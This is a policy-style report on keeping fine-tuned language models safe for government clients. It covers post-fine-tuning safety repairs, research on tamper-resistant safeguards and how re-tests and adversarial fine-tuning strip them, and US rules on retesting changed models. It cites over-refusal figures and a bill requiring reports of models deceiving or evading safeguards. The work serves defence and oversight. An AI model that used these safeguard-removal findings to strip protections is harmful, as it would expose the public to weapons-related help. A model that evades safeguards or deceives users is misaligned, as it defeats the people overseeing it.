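Sometimes an agency must repair a model's alignment after fine-tuning, for instance when a contractor did the fine-tuning carelessly. Most recent work on preserving safety concerns such repairs, according to *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), and many of them need no further training. They can work because the old safeguards often remain in the model. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that newly trained abilities mask these safeguards, which fits Cao's probe results.

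A common repair is to merge the new weights with the old ones:

W_repaired = (1 − α) W_new + α W_old

If α is 0, the fine-tuned model stays as it is, and if α is 1, the client gets the original model back. Better versions use a different α for each layer, with the aim of undoing only the changes that affect safety.

*SafeTune* (2026) describes a case close to what a health agency might do. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-weight model on 8,000 conversations between doctors and patients cut its refusals of harmful requests from 87.0 to 57.5 per cent. The good results on medical exam questions therefore do not extend to open-ended medical conversation, at least in this model. Merging layer by layer took less than five seconds and hardly changed the score on medical questions, but it raised refusals only to 72.0 per cent, recovering about half of the drop.

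*TRACE* (2026) finds that merging methods generally trade safety against usefulness. Safe LoRA, another repair, adjusts the adapter's changes to fit a direction that represents safety, but it can fail on either measure. When Wang, Shi and colleagues tested it on poisoned maths data, it held Llama 3.1 8B's HarmBench attack success rate (ASR) at 9.0 per cent. However, maths accuracy was 72.9 per cent, slightly below the 73.4 per cent the model scored before training, so the repair had apparently undone the training along with the damage. On Qwen2.5 7B, trained to classify film reviews, it left the ASR at 95.0 per cent.

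A newer proposal is to reverse the edit that Arditi's team used to remove refusals. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes copying the base model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights. This might suit a hospital, but an agency that had just paid to reduce over-refusal would have to check that the repair didn't bring it back.

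### Steering at run time

An operator can also correct the fine-tuned model as it generates text, without changing its weights. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) does this with a second, general-purpose model that still has its safety training. The second model can come from a different family, because a setup step uses 100 prompts to fit a mapping from its internal states to those of the fine-tuned model.

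For each request, the specialised model first writes a few tokens on its own. The system compares its internal state with the states that go with safe and unsafe answers. If the answer looks safe, the model simply carries on. If not, the guide supplies a direction, d, that leads from the answer in progress towards a safe one, and the system adds it to the model's internal state, h:

h ← h + αρd

Here ρ is the usual size of the internal state and α grows with the apparent danger. The steering lasts for 50 tokens, and then the specialised model finishes the response without it.

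The benefit was small. A coding model wrote insecure code in 14 per cent of 351 tests, down from 18 per cent. A maths model handled 96 per cent of sensitive questions safely, up from 92 per cent, and a medical model stayed at 99 per cent. Task scores hardly changed. Answers took 1.3 times as long, and the operator has to keep a second model running. The trigger also has to be chosen carefully, because a fixed threshold ruined the models' abilities when set too low and let unsafe answers through when set too high.

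Older methods that blend the two models' word choices can fail much more badly. With one guide, a maths model's accuracy fell from 79.0 to 27.7 per cent, mostly because the guide made it keep writing after it had given the right answer.

*HyperSafe* (2026) reports a far larger gain. It uses a network to generate a safety add-on for each fine-tuned model from that model's internal states. Harmful responses fell from 19–31 per cent to below 1 per cent, and average task accuracy stayed within 1 per cent. Training the network requires fine-tuning a collection of models first, but each new model then needs only a quick calibration.

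Run-time methods suit accreditation because they leave the tested weights unchanged. On a closed network, however, the operator can switch the steering off without the developer knowing.

### Deciding what to preserve

Nearly all these methods aim to preserve the base version's behaviour. DER stores its logits, the constrained loss stays close to its probabilities, and merging brings back its weights. This suits a client who is happy with the old refusals, but a method that worked perfectly would also preserve gpt-oss-20b's refusal of 97 per cent of the veterans' legitimate questions.

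Some methods may make models refuse more harmless requests. On harmless requests that look harmful, Alssum's models refused 1.3 per cent of the time after ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned maths data and 14.4 per cent of the time with DER. The rate for ordinary fine-tuning was low because the resulting model complied with almost everything. LwF did better than DER, refusing 3.0 per cent of the time, but it was also the method that collapsed when more of the data was harmful.

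A government client therefore has to rewrite the standard before training starts. It would need to list the requests the model should now answer and those it should still refuse, with a good response to each. The base version could draft many of the new answers if the developer gave it a written policy saying what the users are cleared to ask, and cleared staff could correct the drafts. Fraser's team found that training on a model's own answers did far less damage than training on human ones, so this might also do less damage than having officials write everything. Where the base version refuses despite the policy, people would have to write the answer.

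The developer could then replay both lists, the old refusals for nerve agents and the new answers to authorised questions about explosives. There is a precedent for this format, since half of the safety data that Alssum's team used consisted of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The constrained loss could use the base version with the policy in place as its "old" model, so that it penalises the new answers less. Merging is harder to adapt because the original weights contain both the wanted and unwanted refusals, and a client who already had a model with only the wanted ones would not need to merge.

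## Can a model be built to resist the removal of its safeguards?

Nobody has yet shown how to build a capable language model whose safeguards hold against a competent attacker who has the weights. The most durable method is to leave dangerous material out of the pre-training data, so that the model never learns it. But researchers dispute how much protection this gives, and the method does little to protect refusals or honesty.

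The attacker might be a later contractor who finds the refusals inconvenient, a thief who has copied the weights, or a foreign service that has captured a device with a model on it. Filters and monitors don't help, because anyone who holds the weights can run the model without them. Ordinary safety training offers little protection, since fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can undo it.

### What tamper resistance means

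Let θ be the weights the developer releases, U(θ) the model's score on useful tasks and H(θ) its score on harmful ones. An attack, a, is any way of retraining the model, and A(B) is the set of all attacks that someone with budget B can afford. The model is tamper-resistant up to that budget if:

U(θ) ≥ u, and H(a(θ)) ≤ h for every a in A(B)

The developer chooses the limits u and h. Without the first condition, the developer could succeed by filling the weights with noise. Researchers usually count the budget in training steps, each of which is one update of the weights.

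A model can also become useless during the attack. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful only if the model keeps at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. When they dropped that rule and looked only for harmful answers, one attack cut Qwen3 8B's score on that test from 59 to 18 per cent. A model in that state may agree to help with a weapon, but its help would probably be of little use.

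A tester can try only some attacks, so a test can show that a safeguard is weak but can't show that it will resist every attack.

Government clients need a further condition that this research mostly leaves out. If the developer has authorised a customisation c, U(c(θ)) should also be high. Otherwise, the safeguard will stop the client from adapting the model.

### Rehearsing the attack during training

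The best-known method is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It is a form of meta-learning, which means training a model with a view to how it will respond to later training. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Give the model an ordinary safeguard, such as training that suppresses its knowledge of biological weapons.
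2. Copy the model and attack the copy with 64 steps of fine-tuning.
3. Measure how well the safeguard survived in the copy, and calculate which change to the weights would have helped it survive.
4. Make that change to the original model, along with a correction that protects its useful abilities.
5. Repeat with other simulated attacks, 750 times in the main experiments.

The training looks for weights θ that minimise:

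λ_TR × E[L_TR(a(θ))] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

E is the average over the simulated attacks. L_TR is low when the safeguard still works after an attack. L_retain is low when the model still predicts harmless text well and its internal states on that text stay close to their original values. The two λs set the relative weight of the goals.

The choice of L_TR matters a lot. For weapons knowledge, TAR rewards entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when it considers every token equally likely, so a successful defence leaves the attacked model unsure which token comes next. Maximising the attacker's training error worked less well. The error rose sharply for the attacker's first few steps but stayed low afterwards, so an attacker only had to keep training.

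Tamirisa's team tested Llama 3 8B on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge that is related to weapons but not dangerous itself. Random guessing scores 25 per cent. The scores after attack are averages over up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning.

| Subject | No safeguard | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | Best other method, after attack |
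|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

These figures would have been a breakthrough if they had held up. But TAR also lowered scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and it protected refusals much less well than it protected restrictions on knowledge. After attack, the model complied with 63.9 per cent of harmful requests, against 72.5 per cent for the same model with ordinary refusal training, and its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

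### Scrambling what the model represents

Other methods target a model's internal states. Representation noising (RepNoise) trains the model so that its internal states on harmful questions and answers look like random noise at every layer. This is meant to leave no usable harmful information for an attacker who removes the model's refusals.

Circuit breaking is similar. The developer trains small adapters at several layers to keep the model's internal states on harmless text unchanged and to turn its states on harmful text at right angles to the old ones. For example, if an old state were (3, 4), the new one could be (4, −3), because their cosine similarity is zero. Later layers then can't process the new state as they did the old one.

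"Unlearning" methods train a finished model to lose particular knowledge. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that they seem to hide knowledge more than they remove it, and notes that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken state-of-the-art methods. So an agency's contractor could undo such a safeguard by accident.

### What the re-tests found

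*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-tested RepNoise and TAR using the models their developers had released. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples. Qi's team ran the same attacks five times each, changing only the random order of the training data. At two of the three settings, the most successful run left the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one.

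TAR failed in the same way. The original results were within the range of the new ones, so nobody had misreported them. But when the team repeated three of the attacks five times each, the best run of each attack brought the model's biology score above 60 per cent, close to the score of the model without TAR. Averaging over many attacks hides these runs, even though an attacker needs only one to succeed.

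An early version of TAR also looked safer than it was because of how the test questions were formatted. It scored about 25 per cent in the standard format but over 45 per cent in the model's normal chat format. The developers released a second version that fixed this but gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

The side effects went well beyond biology:

| Measure | Original model | TAR, second version |
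|---|---|---|
| School maths problems solved | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming problems solved | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests complied with, SORRY-Bench | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests complied with, HEx-PHI | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The last two rows matter most here because they show that training meant to protect one safeguard weakened others. A client's own fine-tuning can cause the same kind of unintended change. Adding tamper resistance to a government version is a further customisation, so the developer should retest the model afterwards.

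The label "tamper-resistant" gives a buyer almost no information on its own. Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims, and cite the ratings given to safes as an example. A "TL-15" rating certifies that a safe will resist an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim about a model would state the tools, the budget and the worst result over repeated attempts.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

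A developer who can't reliably remove knowledge from a finished model can try to keep it out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with that biology filtered out.

The filter has two stages. The first searches every document for terms taken from a collection of 24,453 papers on the subject, and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. More than 90 per cent of documents pass. A small language model then classifies the rest, and the filter removes those classified as dangerous. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training. The "strong" version skips the second stage and removes everything the first stage flags, about 8 per cent of the pre-training documents.

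The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They also substantially resisted an attack in which the researchers fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The researchers estimate that this is more than ten times the resistance earlier methods gave. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked. The Wikipedia result may be more useful to a government client, whose contractors are more likely to train on harmless documents than to attack the model.

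Filtering can't stop a model from using facts that someone gives it. When the prompt included a passage with the answer, the filtered models did well on a set of 1,000 questions about dangerous biology. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. Someone who already has the right passage may need the model less, though a capable model could still explain the passage or combine it with others.

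The attack's budget is also small in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at about $200. O'Brien's team argues that good data would cost an attacker more than computing, since building WMDP and its training material cost over $200,000. That is probably true for a lone criminal, but a foreign weapons programme has its own experts and documents, as does a defence laboratory that wants to retrain a government model.

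### How much protection does ignorance give?

Two papers from 2026 cast doubt on the size of the benefit. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked many protected models at several training speeds and counted the steps each model needed to score 60 per cent on the WMDP biology questions. The table gives the average number of steps at whichever speed needed the fewest.

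| Safeguard | Steps to reach 60% |
|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B) | 10 |
| Circuit breaking | 23 |
| RepNoise | 30 |
| TAR | 66 |
| Strong data filtering | 126 |

Filtering ranks first, but its 126 steps are far short of 10,000. The comparison is rough because the filtered model is different from Llama and less capable. RepNoise's poor result here is more believable because Rosati led the original work on it.

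Some of the gap probably comes from the scoring. O'Brien's team found that a program could score 46 per cent on the WMDP biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. They removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also tested their models without showing the choices. The filtered model scored 41 per cent on the standard questions before any attack, and some of its later gains may have come from better test-taking.

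The second paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), makes the more basic objection that what a model knows and how fast it can learn are separate matters. Its simplest example is a model that answers aX to the question X, where X is 1 or −1 and the right answer is X itself. At release a is 0, so the model answers 0 to everything and reveals nothing. Its error is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. One training step of size 1 therefore moves a to 1, and the model then answers every question correctly.

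They then rewrote the weights of O'Brien's models in an equivalent form that leaves every answer unchanged but alters how the model responds to training. After 293 steps, the rewritten filtered model scored 69.3 per cent on the questions it had trained on, compared with 58.5 per cent without the rewriting and 68.9 per cent for the unfiltered model. They could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance.

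That conclusion seems too strong. On questions not used in the attack, the rewritten filtered model scored 54.0 per cent and the unfiltered one 60.0 per cent. Some of the advantage may therefore have survived, though with three runs each the difference could be chance. The attack was also much shorter than O'Brien's. The result does show that the number of steps an attacker needs is a poor measure of what a model has learned, and that a developer can't offer a guarantee just by proving that the dangerous text was never in the data. The developer would also have to put a limit on how fast any affordable attack could progress, and nobody has done that for a frontier model.

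Better filters may help. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, which suppressed the unwanted ability in the model with less damage to its other abilities. The benefit grew with model size, but the researchers had not tested models with more than about 7 billion weights. They warn that a much larger model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

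### Where the best results stand

Hossain and colleagues ran the broadest test of how well refusals resist removal. They used nine kinds of attack on 21 open models, including five with added protection, and searched for the most damaging settings of each attack. They scored answers from 0 (no harmful help) to 1 (specific and convincing harmful help). Every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack while keeping most of its general ability. In a smaller trial, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to attack as the 8-billion versions.

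They also applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. TAR did slightly better than the others on one model, lowering the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79, and had no effect on two other models. The version that TAR's developers released had a lower worst score, but its result on the general test had dropped from about 45 to 18 per cent before any attack.

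The defences worked better against a weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and only 2 per cent harmful data. After some tuning, a defence called Booster cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on one Llama model. This attack looks a lot like what could happen by accident when a client trains a model on its own archive, so a defence that fails against a thief might still be worth having.

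*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes data curation as a state-of-the-art way to make models safer under modification, and says that the best unlearning methods withstand only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

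*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that someone who runs a model on their own machines may be able to get harmful answers by manipulating its prompts or internal states, with fewer resources than fine-tuning would take. A safeguard could therefore pass every test of resistance to retraining and still fail against these methods.

#### Making the model hard to train at all

In their February paper, Rosati and colleagues also propose a different kind of defence, called SpecDef. The largest step size that keeps training stable is roughly 1/L, where L measures how quickly the slope of the model's error changes as the weights change. SpecDef multiplies some of the numbers that determine L by a thousand or more, then adds a layer that cancels the effect on the model's answers. An attacker who retrains the model with steps of the usual size wrecks it, and steps small enough to avoid this are too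 small to teach it anything.

Applying SpecDef to a 20-billion-weight model took less than 15 seconds, and test scores for Llama 3.1 8B changed by no more than about one point. At high settings, every attempt to retrain Llama on dangerous biology broke the model within a few dozen steps. But the researchers proved that an attacker who understands the method can restore normal training, with effort that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training down. The researchers therefore present SpecDef as protection against accidents and casual misuse, and say its guarantees against a skilled attacker are limited.

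### Do these methods suit government versions?

Filtering training data works much better against some dangers than others. A model needs precise facts to help someone make a nerve agent, and a developer can leave those facts out because they come from a small part of the training data. But a model can flatter an analyst or invent a source without any rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering works for scientific knowledge but not for what they call propensities, such as toxicity or a readiness to comply with harmful requests. They tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

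None of the experiments here measured honesty after an attack. A developer who wants a government model to stay truthful through later retraining has no tested way to ensure that it does.

Filtering also removes knowledge that some clients need. A defence laboratory that studies nerve agents would have little use for a model that knows nothing about them. But filtered models can still use whatever someone puts in the prompt, and this weakness could be an advantage on a secure network. O'Brien's team suggests that a provider could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive knowledge for trusted users only. The agency would then control access to the documents, and someone who stole the weights would not get the knowledge. Anthropic's switchable knowledge modules have a similar purpose, but they keep the dangerous knowledge in part of the model, which someone could steal.

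Methods that slow all training are harder to combine with customisation. SpecDef slows a contractor's training whether it teaches the model a new language or removes its refusals. The developer could customise the model first and lock it afterwards, but would have to keep an unlocked copy for the next round of changes, and the protection would then depend on keeping that copy secure.

American developers also have a legal reason to hesitate. The D.C. Circuit majority counted restrictions that Anthropic had built into Claude as grounds for excluding the company. A safeguard that the client can't remove even when it has the model's weights would presumably be clearer grounds for exclusion than an ordinary refusal, though no court has ruled on such a safeguard.

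In a secure cloud, access control probably works better than building resistance into the model, and it doesn't take ten points off the model's general knowledge. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that only people who can reach the weights can attack them. If users and contractors can send prompts but can't copy or retrain the model, they can't fine-tune its refusals away. Access control also protects honesty and every other trained property equally, whereas TAR, circuit breaking and data filtering each protect only what the developer targeted. SpecDef protects more than those three, but only because it also obstructs authorised retraining.

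Restricting access to a model's weights fails when the weights get out, and it can't restrain whoever runs the network. An agency that hosts its own copy can keep a careless contractor away from the weights, but its leaders can order retraining to remove the safeguards if the contract allows it or nobody enforces the contract. An enemy may also capture a model on a drone or laptop in the field. For those models, it makes sense to leave out weapons knowledge that the mission doesn't need, and to assume that anyone who captures the device can remove the refusals.

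## What do existing rules require when an approved model is changed?

For most government versions, no binding rule clearly requires anyone to retest a language model's behaviour after fine-tuning. Weapons are the main exception. American accreditation deals mainly with security, and a fine-tuned model can run on the same servers with the same access controls as the model it replaces. The Department of Defense tests how each new Claude model behaves, but does not appear to be legally required to.

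The important questions for each set of rules are whether fine-tuning counts as a change, who decides that, and whether anyone must then test the model's behaviour or only its security.

### Security approvals

Before an American agency runs a system, a senior official normally has to accept the risk in a written authorization to operate. For cloud services, much of the evidence comes from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which assesses a service once so that many agencies can reuse the result. The Department of Defense adds its own impact levels, which rise with the sensitivity of the data. Level 5 covers the more sensitive unclassified material, and Level 6 information up to Secret.

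In June 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA) and the Department authorised Claude for FedRAMP High and for Impact Levels 4 and 5. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described these as the highest cloud security certifications for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. Anthropic has released several models since then.

The general federal standard comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which defines a significant change as one likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy posture. This definition leaves room for disagreement about fine-tuning. For example, a contractor might fine-tune a model to answer analysts' questions and find that its attack success rate on harmful requests rises from 2 to 30 per cent. One official could reasonably decide that the security posture has not changed, because the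 encryption, servers and list of users are the same. Another might reply that a more compliant model is easier to hijack with malicious instructions hidden in a document.

FedRAMP's 2025 standard on significant change notifications is more specific about AI. The cloud provider classifies its own changes as routine, adaptive or transformative. Adding a model to an already approved AI service is adaptive, as long as agency data don't reach a new service. The provider doesn't need permission for an adaptive change but must tell its customers within ten business days of finishing it. It must give notice before a transformative change, and one of the standard's examples is a new AI feature that trains on agency data.

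Fine-tuning on an agency's records might therefore fall into the stricter category, but only because of where the data go. Fine-tuning the same model on public examples could still count as adaptive, even if it weakened the model's refusals more.

On the Department's own networks, federal security controls require staff to analyse the security and privacy effects of a change before they make it. An authorising official then decides whether those effects look serious enough to order a fresh assessment. The official may also ask for tests of refusals or honesty, but the general framework doesn't require them. A contractor could probably attach a small LoRA adapter to an accredited model and record it as an ordinary configuration change.

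A decent reason to keep these rules light is that cloud providers change their software constantly, and requiring approval for every change would delay security fixes. FedRAMP moved away from approving significant changes in advance partly to avoid such delays. But developers can usually identify what a software patch changes, whereas fine-tuning can change behaviour that nobody meant to alter.

### How the Department tests new Claude models

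The Department's handling of Claude goes further than these rules. According to the California court, cloud providers and the Department carry out security tests and independent evaluations of each new Claude model before the Department approves it for operational use. The evaluators give the model prompts that mimic real tasks, then compare its responses with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not perform or supervise this work and only responds to the Department's feedback and requests.

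People who don't work for the developer are testing behaviour, and the process seems to cover any fine-tuning by Anthropic, because a retrained version arrives as a new model and goes through the tests. It is less clear what happens when the change is smaller or someone else makes it. A contractor who rewrites the instructions or relaxes a filter hasn't produced a new Claude model, but users might notice that change more than a switch between two Claude versions.

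The court did not say which baselines the evaluators use. If they compare each model only with its predecessor, small losses can add up. Suppose the original model refuses 97 per cent of truly harmful requests and each of the next five versions refuses three points fewer than the one before. The last version refuses only 82 per cent, yet no single comparison shows a drop of more than three points.

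Human responses are a sensible standard for judging a model's translations or summaries, but a weaker one for judging its refusals. A cleared officer would answer many of the questions that a model declines, so evaluators who use the officer's answers as the standard could mark a proper refusal as an error.

This account rests on Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut. The Department had good reason to challenge it, because thorough testing undermines the claim that Claude might hide dangerous biases. The tests therefore probably take place as described. But the court did not record whether they include harmful requests, or what score would lead the Department to reject a model.

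### Autonomous weapons

The Department's clearest rule on retesting is in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, last reissued in January 2023. The directive requires realistic testing before the military fields such a weapon, and more testing after later changes. For example, if machine learning changes the system's operating state, testers must check again that the weapon has kept its safety features and still works as intended.

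Fine-tuning would count as a change here, and the tests concern behaviour. They include regression tests, which repeat earlier tests on the changed system to find anything that has got worse. If the change creates a new operating state, the testers also have to examine that state.

This suits a weapon with a short list of states, such as searching, tracking and firing. A language model will accept any text, so a tester can't check every state and would have to choose a sample of requests instead, much as researchers do when they measure refusals. The directive requires retesting but doesn't specify which requests to choose.

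The strictest rule also covers only weapon systems. A model that ranks targets for a human officer is not itself a weapon, even if the officer nearly always follows its ranking. The most dangerous uses of a government language model could therefore fall outside it.

A section in the May 2026 subcommittee text of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would narrow this gap. It would require the Department to revise the directive within a year. The new policy would also cover AI that supports or materially influences decisions about the use of force, including systems for "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation". It would need to include procedures for fielding systems rapidly after "material changes to software, models, data, or operational context", and timelines for re-evaluating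 approved systems.

Fine-tuning is plainly a change to a model, but the text does not define "material", so the Department would decide which changes qualify. The text also emphasises speed. The committee's summary refers to "rapid revalidation", which implies some retesting, but the operative clause refers only to rapid fielding. If the Department wanted to move quickly, it could write a policy that satisfies the clause and requires very little testing.

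Lawfare, a legal publication, reports that section 1061 of the 2026 defence authorisation act increases Congress's oversight of the use of autonomous weapons, including its ability to see the Department's legal analysis. That might help Congress notice a missing test, but only for these weapons.

### Civilian agencies

Outside national security, the main American document is M-25-21, the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum on agencies' use of AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before they use it and monitor it afterwards. The monitoring should be able to detect changes to the system, its data or the setting in which people use it.

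Fine-tuning would fit that description, and the tests cover performance as well as security. But the agency decides how much testing a change needs, and its chief AI officer can waive the requirements.

The previous memorandum, M-24-10 of March 2024, required a human review at least once a year and after significant modifications to the AI. The review had to include renewed testing in a real-world context. M-25-21 replaced this with periodic review where feasible. Agencies can still retest after a significant modification, but they are no longer explicitly told to.

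M-26-04, the memorandum with the truth-seeking requirement, still applies after an agency modifies a model, but doesn't require a new honesty test. According to the law firm WilmerHale's note *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), it was uncertain how the major AI companies would carry out the order and its guidance.

Like M-26-04, M-25-21 doesn't bind national security systems. Some separate treatment is reasonable, since the White House can't publish detailed rules for secret systems. But secrecy is a reason to withhold the test results, not to weaken the duty to test.

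In March 2026, the GSA proposed a draft clause for AI that other agencies buy through its contracts. Under the draft, an AI system must not refuse to produce outputs or conduct analyses because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

This clause might be easy to satisfy if it covered only the usage policy, because the supplier could delete some terms. But the model's training may still make it refuse lawful questions, and the supplier might then have to retrain it. It is also hard to say which refusals are discretionary. No statute requires a model to refuse most questions about nerve agents, so a strict reader could count even those refusals as discretionary. The clause could therefore lead suppliers to customise models, and make it risky for them to preserve the refusals that everyone would want to keep.

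### The 2026 defence authorisation act

Each year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the Department. The act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, contains the closest thing the United States has to a general system for assessing military AI. The text of the main provision is in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), an entry in ETO AGORA's database of AI laws.

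Section 1533 tells the Department to set up a team under its chief digital and AI officer and gives it these deadlines:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Name organisations to lead on different uses of AI |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish a standard assessment framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess all major AI systems with it |

The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles, so it will cover behaviour as well as security. LawAI, which analyses AI law and policy, considers it one of the act's most important provisions for overseeing AI.

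But the section doesn't mention fine-tuning or require a new assessment when someone changes a model. The closest requirement is for "time periods for validating" models. If the team set a period of one year, a contractor could fine-tune a model the day after its assessment, and nobody would have to reassess it for almost a year. The team can add a rule about modified models but doesn't have to.

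The definition of a major system also leaves out many customised models. A system qualifies only if at least 500 people in the Department use it each year, among other conditions. A version fine-tuned for 200 specialists in chemical weapons would be exempt from the compulsory assessment, even though its training data might pose more risk than the training data of a chatbot for the whole force.

Another clause lets the Department rely on assessments by other agencies. This avoids duplicated work, but a team could mistakenly accept results for the base version as evidence about a customised one. The framework would have to record exactly which weights each agency tested, and with what instructions and filters.

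ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) sets out a separate duty to write a security policy for AI. The policy covers "model tampering" and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and it calls for testing and monitoring throughout a system's life. Its aim is to protect systems from "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", so it is unlikely to catch unintended damage from work that the Department itself ordered. An authorised contractor could retrain a model to refuse less without tampering with it, although the same change made by an enemy would clearly be tampering.

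Intelligence agencies have their own provisions, including section 6602, which Lawfare reports makes each agency track the safety, transparency and trustworthiness, among other qualities, of AI that it buys or builds. This tracking should continue after deployment, so it could in principle reveal a decline in those qualities after fine-tuning. Section 6603, as reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, adds testing standards "in proportion to risk" and secure computing environments where agencies can test a model before they acquire it.

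Those tests come too early to show the effects of an agency's own fine-tuning. The examples given of common uses are machine translation, object detection and object recognition, for which accuracy matters much more than refusal. A third clause extends the intelligence agencies' AI policies to models "generally available to the public" that the agencies host in classified environments. Claude Gov is not available to the public, so it would have to come under the agencies' ordinary policies on AI they procure. It probably does, but the drafters seem to have had unmodified commercial models in mind.

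Under the same section, nothing in these additions authorises officials to direct a vendor to alter a model "to favor a particular viewpoint". A request for fewer refusals on military subjects would not obviously break this rule.

### Bills before Congress

Several proposals for 2027 come closer to addressing the problem. By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version of the 2027 defence act, but the Senate's version had only passed committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) interpreted both versions as an effort by lawmakers to limit the Pentagon's power over policy.

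The House subcommittee text calls for a framework that aims to put new AI systems on the Department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The framework would include adversarial testing and a registry of each system's versions, which would at least record that a model had changed. It would also let officials reuse documents from earlier authorisations, and annual reports to Congress would track progress towards the 30-day goal.

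Thirty days may be enough for a public model, but a customised one takes longer because the developer has to fine-tune the new base version before anyone can test the result. If officials counted the 30 days from the base version's release, testing would come last and be the easiest step to shorten.

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in October 2026, is the bill that deals most directly with models already in use. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would apply to companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions. They would have to tell the Department about their security measures, access to model weights, and "concerning" behaviour such as evading safeguards or acting without a prompt. They would also have to certify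 at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate, report a national security incident such as stolen weights within 72 hours, and report a material vulnerability or worrying conduct within seven days.

The Senate committee had already put a very similar section in its defence bill in June. Under the text on Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), a bill-tracking page, contractors would report the "unauthorized alteration" of fine-tuning data, system prompts, safety filters, monitoring systems and several other parts. This is a good list of the places where customisation happens, but the word "unauthorized" excludes changes that a client requests.

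The clause on behaviour is more useful because it covers "deceptive behavior" and "evasion of safeguards" whatever their cause. A contractor that found authorised fine-tuning had made a model deceive its users would have to report it if the effect was serious enough to matter to the contract or to national security.

However, a contractor can only report behaviour it knows about. The bill would not require any particular test after fine-tuning, and a company like Anthropic can't read the prompts or answers on the Department's own systems. The duty to report also applies only to contractors. If the Department's staff fine-tuned a model themselves, they would be most likely to notice a problem, but this section would not require them to report it. The House text has a broader programme for tracking AI incidents within the Department, which might cover such a case.

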